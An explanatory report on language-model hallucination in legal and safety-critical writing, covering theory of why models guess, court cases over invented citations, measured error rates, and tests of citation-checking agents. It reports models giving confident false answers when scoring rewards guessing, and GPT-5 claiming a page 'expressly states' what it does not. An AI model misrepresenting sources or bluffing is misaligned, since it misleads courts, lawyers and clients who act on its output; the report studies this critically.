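# Risks of using language models for legal and safety-critical text

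## What semantic reliability requires and why language models can fall short

Language models are computer programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on them. Lawyers use these programs to draft court filings, hospitals use them to draft clinical notes and replies to patients, and companies use them to answer customers on their websites. Loose wording is acceptable in much of this writing, but not in a court citation, a drug dose, an altitude in an instruction to a pilot or a statement of refund policy, because each of these is either right or wrong and someone will act on it.

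Semantic reliability is how dependably a system's output means what it has to mean, whatever its wording. A hard constraint is a requirement that an output either meets or breaks, with no partial credit, such as "the cited case exists". Contracts contain many such constraints. Replacing "within" with "after" in the clause "The contractor must destroy the records within 30 days" changes only one of nine words and leaves the sentence grammatical, but it changes the contractor's duty. Destroying the records on day 10 would satisfy the original clause but breach the altered one, which requires keeping them for 30 days, and the reverse is true of destroying them on day 40. A similarity score that counts shared words would rate the two clauses as nearly the same.

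Dependability also means getting the clause right every time. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so one correct answer does not guarantee the next. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent.

### Kinds of failure, and how to count them

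An output is valid in form when it has the right format or grammar. A case citation with two party names, a volume number and a page number has the form of a citation even if no court decided the case. Developers can force a model's output into a required format, but this does not ensure that the content is correct.

Hallucination is the common name for false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. The term covers failures that need different checks. Fabrication means referring to something that does not exist, such as an invented court case, which a search of a case database will usually expose. Misrepresentation means citing a real source for something it does not say, and detecting it requires reading the source. Omission means leaving out something the output had to contain, such as a condition in a contract or a patient's allergy. Checking the output one sentence at a time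 misses omissions because every sentence that remains may be true.

These failures can overlap in a single answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A system might answer yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule does set a 30-day appeal deadline for ordinary civil cases, but the next provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer omits this exception and so misrepresents what the rule means for this user, who might give up on day 35, when there is still time to appeal.

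Abstention is a system declining to answer, or saying that none of the options is right. Needless abstention does harm too, though often less than a wrong answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested abstention on legal holdings and counts wrong picks and needless abstentions separately, because a wrong pick can reach a court filing while a needless abstention means an extra lookup for a lawyer.

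A checker, whether a person or software, can miss real errors or flag correct items. Recall is the share of real errors it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct items it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are false, and a checker flags 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. Its recall is 90 percent and its false positive rate is 10 percent, but about two thirds of its 140 warnings are false alarms, and it misses five false citations.

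### How a model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the developer (the organisation that builds the model or system) runs the model over a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that comes next in the text more probable. The result, called a base model, assigns a probability to each possible next token after any opening. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In a contract, both "within" and "after" fit before "30 days", and nothing in this procedure checks the choice against what the parties agreed.

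Developers then tune the base model in post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Many products add retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to use in its answers, or other tools such as a calculator. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system with customers, patients or courts, often decides which documents the system can search and who reviews its output.

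### Why models produce confident falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces plausible falsehoods to both stages of language model training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

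Their argument about pretraining begins with an assumption that favours the model, namely that the training text contains no errors at all. Sort every plausible text into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Now set up a test of judgment in which half the items come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

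error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a person's birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to texts above the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the gap were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities could still improve its predictions.

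The factor of two comes from comparing the judging test with generation. Each error that the judge passes as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with at least twice that probability, because the judge passes only texts with a model probability above 1/|E|. The judge also rejects valid texts when the model gives them too little probability. If the model's total probability for texts below the threshold is about right, the probability missing from those valid texts must have gone to errors. Producing valid text is therefore at least as hard as judging validity, and a model that cannot separate true from false statements on a subject will generate false ones.

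Some subjects are much harder to judge than others. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern, so it has to have been in the model's training text. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, which the training text repeats many times. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how many similar facts never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a simpler form of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not account for prompts or for "I don't know" as an answer.

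This part of the account explains invented references less well, which matters for court citations. Published works tend to appear repeatedly, on web pages and in other works' references, so few should count as facts seen only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest another cause: neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. A poor fit between model and task also explains some spelling mistakes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials because it receives the word in multi-letter chunks. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out before answering, reliably gave the correct count of 1.

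Post-training should remove many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is hindered because developers choose and tune models by their scores on tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Under that rule, a model scores better on average by guessing than by answering "I don't know." Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

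Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and to announce that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. The expected score for a model that is 90 percent sure is then 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for abstaining, so guessing improves the expected score only above 90 percent confidence. The table shows how the threshold changes the value of the same guess.

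| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering when 80 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring in the prompt. With penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. The team also tried a simple safeguard, which was to ask the model twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When the prompt didn't state the scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, which would lower its rank on an accuracy leaderboard. But when the same answers are regraded with one point off for each error, the safeguard raises GPT-5's score from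 0.05 to 0.28.

A finished product can still avoid falsehoods. The pretraining bound applies to calibrated base models, and Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that avoids errors by using a database of questions and answers, plus a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, explains that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer, but a model can decline those questions. Retrieval is a partial remedy, since the system may be able to fetch a document containing a fact that appeared only once in training, or never. However, when the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess, and a fetched document does not prevent a miscalculation.

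Knowing many facts and declining questions one can't answer correctly are separate abilities, and tests now measure them separately. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 percent, on a factual recall test run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate. On an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, the highest accuracy was 67 percent, and MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent. A model that knows little can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it would get wrong.

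The theory also leaves out some failures that matter in practice. It defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so it can miss harmful omissions. For example, a clinical note that omits an allergy may contain no false statements. The scoring treats trivial and lethal errors alike. The theory also excludes errors that depend on facts outside the conversation, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a correct answer about cellphones.

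### Whether text alone can teach meaning

A more basic objection is that a system trained on text never learns what the text means. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and argue that a system cannot learn that relation from forms alone. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders, learns to predict their replies and then impersonates one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but it fails when the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any actual stick. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this argument assumes that reference to objects determines meaning. A postage stamp could be made of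 glass or exist only online; people understand the concept through its relations to payment, letters and delivery, and text contains much information about such relations.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that a model's words may refer to things in the world, though they do not claim to have settled the matter. Someone who has read a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because the use of the name traces back to him, and a model's training text has the same kind of history. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, have since proved an upper limit on how often any system can recover a speaker's intended meaning from the utterance alone. This limit is lower when more of the meaning depends on context. Cheng and Cotterell also point out that the most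 capable models no longer train on text alone, and Bender and Koller had already exempted systems whose training data includes more than form.

For someone deciding whether to rely on a drafted contract or dosage, the outcome of this dispute matters less than measured error rates. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that Bender and Koller's argument does not by itself predict how a model will perform on tasks carried out entirely in language. A system with no grasp of meaning might copy "within 30 days" correctly ten thousand times, while a person who understands the clause can still type "after" by mistake. A hospital or law firm needs to know how many drafts in a thousand contain such an error and how many of those its checks catch, and both sides of the dispute could count these without agreeing on what meaning is.

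## Court filings that cite invented or misdescribed cases

Courts have the fullest public record of errors in AI-written text. Lawyers and litigants must cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and their opponents have reason to check those citations. A judge who finds a false citation often describes it in a public order.

### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became widely known through a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata sued in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck and injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights. On March 1 his lawyers filed a response citing decisions in which courts had supposedly let similar claims go ahead.

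In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) reconstructed how the response was prepared. Steven Schwartz, who usually practised in state courts, researched it with ChatGPT and wrote it. He could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but looked up none of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel also searched for the cases, could not find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Before the lawyers responded, Schwartz had searched for the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. He later testified that he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to get: "I just never thought it could be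 made up." The lawyers filed excerpts of *Varghese* and other supposed decisions anyway.

*Varghese* was formatted like a real decision, with three named judges, a docket number and a page reference in the Federal Reporter, the series that prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. But one of the judges sat on a different court, and the docket number and page reference belonged to other cases. The text began with a claim over one man's death, moved without explanation to another man whom an airline had refused to let board, and broke off without a conclusion. Several of the decisions it cited did not exist either. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued *Varghese* confirmed that it was not authentic.

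Castel saw nothing inherently improper in a lawyer using a reliable AI tool. He sanctioned the lawyers for acting in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and misleading the court, once by falsely claiming that LoDuca was on vacation. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done in March or April. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a total of $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. There were six such opinions, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

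The invented case then nearly entered the legal record. Castel attached *Varghese* to his order as an exhibit, and Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American databases of case law, imported its full text and linked the citations inside it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both companies replaced the text with an image within a few days. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in an order disciplining a lawyer for the same kind of mistake.

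### How many cases there are, and who files them

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used count of these cases. His database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on false material generated by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee recorded his hundredth confirmed or suspected case in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

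Of the 2,203 matters in the database in October, Demir counted 933, or 42 percent, in which someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Some of those filings also contained invented cases. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), for example, a lawyer cited a real appeals decision, *Dow AgroSciences*, several times in a dispute about which evidence the court could consider. In one place he added in parentheses that the appeals court had refused extra evidence where the issues were "legal and policy-based, not technical." The judge read the decision and found nothing of the kind in it. Checking only that the case existed would not have caught the error, because the citation led to a real case at the right page.

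Of the 1,058 American cases in the database in June 2026, about 60 percent came from self-represented litigants and 40 percent from attorneys, UNC Law Library reported. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project, that by November more than 800 cases worldwide involved licensed lawyers. The database also includes cases involving prosecutors and judges. In one case from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, it lists a judge as the person who used AI and records four fabricated citations.

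The count has recently begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, a pace that would bring the last quarter to about 200. Charlotin credits better models and tools. Some of the drop may disappear as he finds more decisions from recent months, and the 2026 total so far is still 1,390, against fewer than 950 for all earlier years combined.

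Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts because there are relatively few cases. He may be right, but his database can't establish this. It doesn't record how many filings people prepared with AI, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate, and it omits false citations that nobody noticed or that judges didn't mention. Measuring how often models produce false citations requires an experiment.

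### How often models invent citations

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports a test at Princeton University of eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers gave each model the same 92 prompts, which asked for legal documents like the ones in which courts had found false citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database run by the Free Law Project.

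A citation counted as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name did not match the case at the cited location. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348," but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A citation to a real case counted as correct even if the case did not support the claim, so the rates are a lower limit on the share of citations a judge would object to.

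GPT-3.5 got about 25 percent of its citations wrong in this sense. The best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, got 1.23 percent wrong, but the later GPT-5.1 got 6.57 percent wrong. The difference between the last two rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models do not reliably invent fewer cases.

They also found that newer models put more citations into each document and cite less famous cases. GPT-3.5 cited mostly landmark cases, and other courts had cited its median case over 500 times. For GPT-4o, that median fell as low as 105. Obscure cases should be harder for a model to recall, but that cannot fully explain the later rise in errors, because GPT-4o cited them and still had the lowest error rate.

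A small rate per citation becomes a large one per document. If each citation has a probability p of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that a brief with n citations contains at least one invented case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 citations and p = 0.0123, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.9877²⁰, or about 22 percent. At the GPT-5.1 rate, it is about 74 percent.

| Model | Citations invented | At least one in 10 | At least one in 20 | At least one in 40 |
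|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, best release | 1.23% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% | 74% | 93% |

To keep the chance of an invented case below 1 percent in a 20-citation brief, a model could invent no more than about one citation in 2,000. The table also shows that the risk rises with the number of citations. At GPT-4o's rate, a model that cited 40 cases per brief instead of 20 would put at least one invented case into 39 percent of its briefs.

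Assuming that citations are invented independently of one another probably overstates the chance that a brief contains at least one invented case. American courts have observed that a model is more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports the lawyer's point, so invented cases should cluster in briefs with weak arguments. At the GPT-5.1 rate, a 20-citation brief contains 1.3 invented cases on average. If all the invented cases fell in one brief out of five, each of those briefs would have six or seven, and the chance that a brief contains at least one would be 20 percent instead of 74. A lawyer cannot tell beforehand which briefs contain invented cases, so every citation still needs checking.

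All eight models are now out of date, and tests of newer ones have mostly measured different things. Demir's October 2026 experiment included Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. He gave each model a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and asked it to choose the missing description from a list. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he replaced the right answer on the list with a similar description of another case, so the correct choice was "none of these." Gemini did best among the six text-generating models but still picked a wrong description for 38 percent of those passages. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, did so for 86 percent. The models used little reasoning and could not look anything up, and choosing from a list is different from drafting a brief, so these rates should not be compared with Liu and colleagues' figures. But the experiment does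 reproduce the situation that courts describe, in which no authority fits and the model supplies one anyway.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The cases in those examples were real. This fits with Charlotin's falling numbers, and some of the fall may come from errors becoming harder to notice.

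### Research tools that look cases up

Companies that sell legal databases offer a different kind of product, built on retrieval. The software turns a lawyer's question into a search, which may match exact words, similar meaning, or both. The search returns a handful of passages from decisions, statutes and commentary. The software adds these to the model's input along with the question and an instruction to answer from them, and the model writes an answer with links to the documents. Since the links lead to documents in the database, this should prevent most invented cases.

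The search may still miss the leading case, or return one from another state or one that a later court has overruled. These errors are likely with legal questions because two decisions can use nearly the same words and reach opposite results. Even when the search finds the right decision, the model may mistake one side's argument for the court's ruling, or add a statement from its training data and link it to a source that does not support it. The database must also be free of invented cases. For a few days in June 2023, a search of Westlaw or Lexis could have returned the text of the invented case *Varghese*.

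In *Hallucination-Free?*, released in 2024 and published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale measured hallucinations in answers to legal questions. They wrote more than 200 questions and registered their plan before running the test, so that they could not adjust it to suit the outcome. Some questions had a false premise. For example, they asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the decision that established a right to same-sex marriage, when in fact she had joined the majority. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it.

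By that measure, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17 percent of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33 percent, and GPT-4, working without retrieval, on 43 percent. Retrieval therefore helped, but the tools fell far short of the hallucination-free answers some vendors had advertised. These percentages can't be compared with the 1.23 and 6.57 percent from the ChatGPT experiment because they are shares of answers rather than citations, and they include misstatements of law and misread sources as well as invented cases.

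Both vendors disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters replied that AI-Assisted Research had been about 90 percent accurate in its own tests, which were based on how customers used the product. LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that linked citations would lead to real documents, not that answers would be perfect. Thomson Reuters's reply has some merit, because Magesh and colleagues chose many of their questions to be difficult and a product might well do better on routine ones, but 90 percent accuracy would still leave one answer in ten wrong. LexisNexis in effect conceded the main point, since a working link can lead a lawyer to a real case that the answer misdescribes. Both companies have changed their products since 2024, so the rates apply only to the earlier versions.

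A later comparison was more favourable to AI. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a report in which three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered 200 legal research questions. The four products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, while lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored 69 percent. The scores combined the accuracy of each answer, the quality of its sources and how ready it was to send to a client.

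The Vals report does not contradict the study by Magesh and colleagues, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose tools that study tested, did not take part. The Vals report also measures how lawyers perform without the tools. Lawyers working alone also give wrong or badly supported answers, so a firm deciding whether to buy such a tool should compare it with them rather than expect perfection. An overall score is less useful to a judge reading a brief, because an answer can earn most of its marks and still contain a false quotation.

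In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found false quotations in a brief filed by a court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe. His client, John Farris, had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing the part of his sentence that punished him for a leadership role. The brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results," made the judges suspicious because CoCounsel is an AI product sold with Westlaw. They then found three quotations that did not appear in any of the cited sources or in any other authority they could locate.

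All the sources in Howe's brief were real, but the brief described *United States v. Washington* as reversing an increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld the increase. It also quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had conceded that he had. Both errors concerned the only question in Farris's appeal.

Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. *Farris* shows that a product from an established legal publisher can put false quotations into a brief, and that an experienced lawyer can work on that brief for hours without catching them. It does not show that retrieval failed, because the judges did not establish whether CoCounsel had searched for cases while drafting. Demir mentions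 another case, in which a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Why the signer is responsible

Howe had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, answered the court promptly and accepted full responsibility. The judges acknowledged this but refused to pay him for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and replaced him with another lawyer, so Farris had to wait for new briefs.

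LoDuca was responsible because he was the lawyer of record. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a federal trial court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel called this a gatekeeping role. The signer is responsible regardless of who or what wrote the text, so LoDuca answered for a document that Schwartz had drafted. A law firm normally shares the responsibility. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit reached the same result based on lawyers' ethical duties of competence and candour, and added that Howe should not have left supervision of the AI draft to his staff.

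Holding the signer responsible also makes practical sense. The software cannot make promises to the court, and its developer is not a party to the case (a company's liability for what its own chatbot tells customers is a separate matter). The signer is also the person who can most easily check a citation before anyone relies on it. If the signer doesn't, the work passes to the opponent, who must pay for it, and to clerks and judges. Liu and colleagues point out that self-represented litigants are in the worst position, because they lack subscriptions to the commercial databases and often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

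Penalties have grown since *Mata*, though unevenly. Of the 50 latest entries in a late January 2026 version of Charlotin's database, 18 recorded a warning and only four recorded an order to pay money. One of those four orders required a Florida lawyer to pay $7,000 and to speak to law students or bar associations about the experience. Other courts have gone beyond fines. A judge in Arizona struck out a brief and withdrew the lawyer's permission to appear. A court in Tel Aviv dismissed the claim, so the client bore the loss.

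In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite nonexistent cases again and then, according to Scientific American, cited more in the next sentence.

Appeals courts have also widened the grounds for punishment. Berg (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Sanctions Atty Over AI-Generated Errors In Brief* that the Fifth Circuit sanctioned a Texas lawyer in February 2026 over a brief full of fabricated quotations and rebuked her for not being more open about her use of AI. A month later, in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, Judge John K. Bush (2026) addressed briefs that contained more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact, excluding possible typing errors. The Sixth Circuit had ordered the two lawyers to provide copies of the cases they cited and explain how they had checked them, but they replied that the order was void because no judge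 had signed it.

In *Bush*, the court held that an appeal can be frivolous because of the way lawyers argue it, even if better arguments might have won. A single invented case can therefore be enough for a sanction, even if the brief's other citations are genuine. The federal rule on frivolous appeals provides only for costs and fees, so the court also used its inherent power to punish abuse, which requires a finding of bad faith. In *Mata*, the court based that finding largely on what the lawyers did after their citations were challenged. The *Bush* court relied on both the lawyers' refusal to explain themselves and the citations, because any reasonable attorney should know that a case is meritless if its only authority is imaginary.

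### What the new verification rules add

Florida has gone furthest in putting this duty into a written rule. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida amended its rule on signatures, effective June 15, so that everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." The rule also covers people who represent themselves. After notice and a chance to be heard, a court can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

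Florida signers already represented that there were good grounds for a document "to the best of" their knowledge, information and belief. The new clause, which requires cited cases to exist, is stricter because it lacks that qualification. Someone who cites an invented case makes a false representation even if they honestly believe it is real, and good faith matters only when the judge decides whether to impose a penalty.

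A draft from the Texas courts, which was still a proposal in October 2026, has a similar structure. Signers would represent that they had verified the filing's accuracy, and specifically that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated." The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the rule on candour, explaining that lawyers must make sure no authority they cite is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context." Public comment closed on August 6. The California proposal describes misrepresentation more plainly than the other two texts, but it would bind only lawyers, and self-represented people file most of the papers in Charlotin's database.

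States disagree about whether filers should have to disclose AI use. Several Florida circuits had required it, but the state's supreme court abolished those requirements, along with local certificates of accuracy, in favor of one rule about the citations themselves. According to ComplexDiscovery, a California bill would require attorneys to disclose any use of generative AI in the documents they submit and take reasonable steps to verify the output. Disclosure might help a judge decide which filings to check first, but it does not make citations more accurate. It will also become less useful to judges as AI use becomes normal in law offices and most filings carry the notice.

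None of these rules makes misrepresentation easy to find, and it can remain even after a brief is corrected. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in a brief. The opposing lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised it with AI without verifying the citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. California's proposed comment would plainly forbid those descriptions. Under Florida's rule, a judge would first have to decide whether a real case is "accurately cited" when the page number is right but the case does not say what the brief claims.

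## Automated checks of legal citations before filing

A lawyer who must vouch for every citation in a brief can read all the cited decisions or first run software that flags suspicious citations. A simple database search would have caught *Varghese* but not the false descriptions in *Leiske v. Kidd*, so several researchers have tested whether language models can read the cited decisions and catch the errors that a search misses.

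### Five kinds of citation error

An American case citation contains several facts. For example, "*In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, 7 F.3d 357, 364" means that the decision starts on page 357 of volume 7 of the Federal Reporter's third series, and that the passage supporting the lawyer's point is on page 364. Any part of the citation can be wrong, and so can the lawyer's quotations from the decision or description of what the court decided.

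Liu and colleagues built a test set called LePhantomCite that covers all of these errors. It contains 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers put errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are language models' accounts of what a case decided. The researchers checked these accounts against Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations in the full set contain an error.

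The researchers gave 390 of these texts to agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step. Their own agent had up to 30 steps per excerpt to look up citations on CourtListener, search the web, open decisions and search their text. It also kept a list of the citations it had confirmed. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, with the Claude Opus 4.8 model and similar tools. The table gives recall for each kind of error.

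| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Invented a volume, series or page | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Paired one real case's name with another's location | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Moved the page reference within the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Swapped one or two quoted words for synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
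| Misrepresentation | Changed what the case supposedly decided, or used a model's false account | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Over all five kinds, the GPT-5 agent had a recall of 84.4 percent, against 58.2 percent for GPT-5 without the tools. But its precision, the share of its warnings that pointed to real errors, was only 40.8 percent, so about six in ten warnings were false alarms. The F1 score combines the two figures:

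F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the GPT-5 agent, the F1 score is 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / 1.252, or 55.0 percent. The formula keeps the score close to the lower of precision and recall, so a checker cannot get a high score by flagging everything. A program that flagged every citation in LePhantomCite would have a recall of 100 percent, a precision of about 25 percent and an F1 score of about 40 percent.

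Claude Code had the best F1 score, 68.8 percent, because about three quarters of its warnings were right. But it missed nearly every wrong page number, which the F1 score does not show. A law firm comparing two such products would need the recall for each kind of error as well as the F1 score.

The agents failed to catch wrong page numbers partly because they could not always look up the right ones. About a fifth of the decisions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The publishers of the printed reports set the page numbering, and for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis carry it.

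Other misses came from how the GPT-5 agent worked. It ran out of steps on 29.5 percent of the excerpts and looked up the same citation twice on about 40 percent. The median excerpt has two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000, so a full brief would be much harder for the agent to check.

The agent caught some mistakes that nobody had planted. More than ten of its apparent false alarms were slips by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, or volume 624 for volume 642.

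### Why models accept the wrong page

Models also accept wrong page numbers when given the text of the cited page, so missing page numbers do not fully explain the problem. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave fourteen model configurations a paragraph from a court opinion or a brief, along with the text of the page it cited, or the whole decision if the citation named no page. The models were asked whether that text supported the paragraph's claim. Some of the citations were the originals. In others, Verma had replaced the case with an unrelated one or with another case from the same opinion, or had changed only the page number.

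The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases and 74 to 93 percent of the substitutes from the same opinion. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a mismatch easier to see, but did not test this.

This pattern suggests that the models tend to treat overlap in topic as support for a citation. They detect an unrelated case because its subject is different, but a wrong page from the right case concerns the same dispute and often the same statute. In one example, a court had quoted the *Trump Casino* decision for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context." Verma changed the page number from 364, which is correct, to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to page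 371 a sentence about context that does not appear there.

In about two thirds of the GPT-5 errors that Verma examined, GPT-5 wrote in its explanation that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. A lawyer who reads only the explanation has no reason to doubt it. But an ordinary text search would catch many of these errors, provided it allowed for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers put into quotations. When the passage contained a direct quotation and GPT-5 wrongly accepted the page, the quoted words were missing from that page 92 percent of the time.

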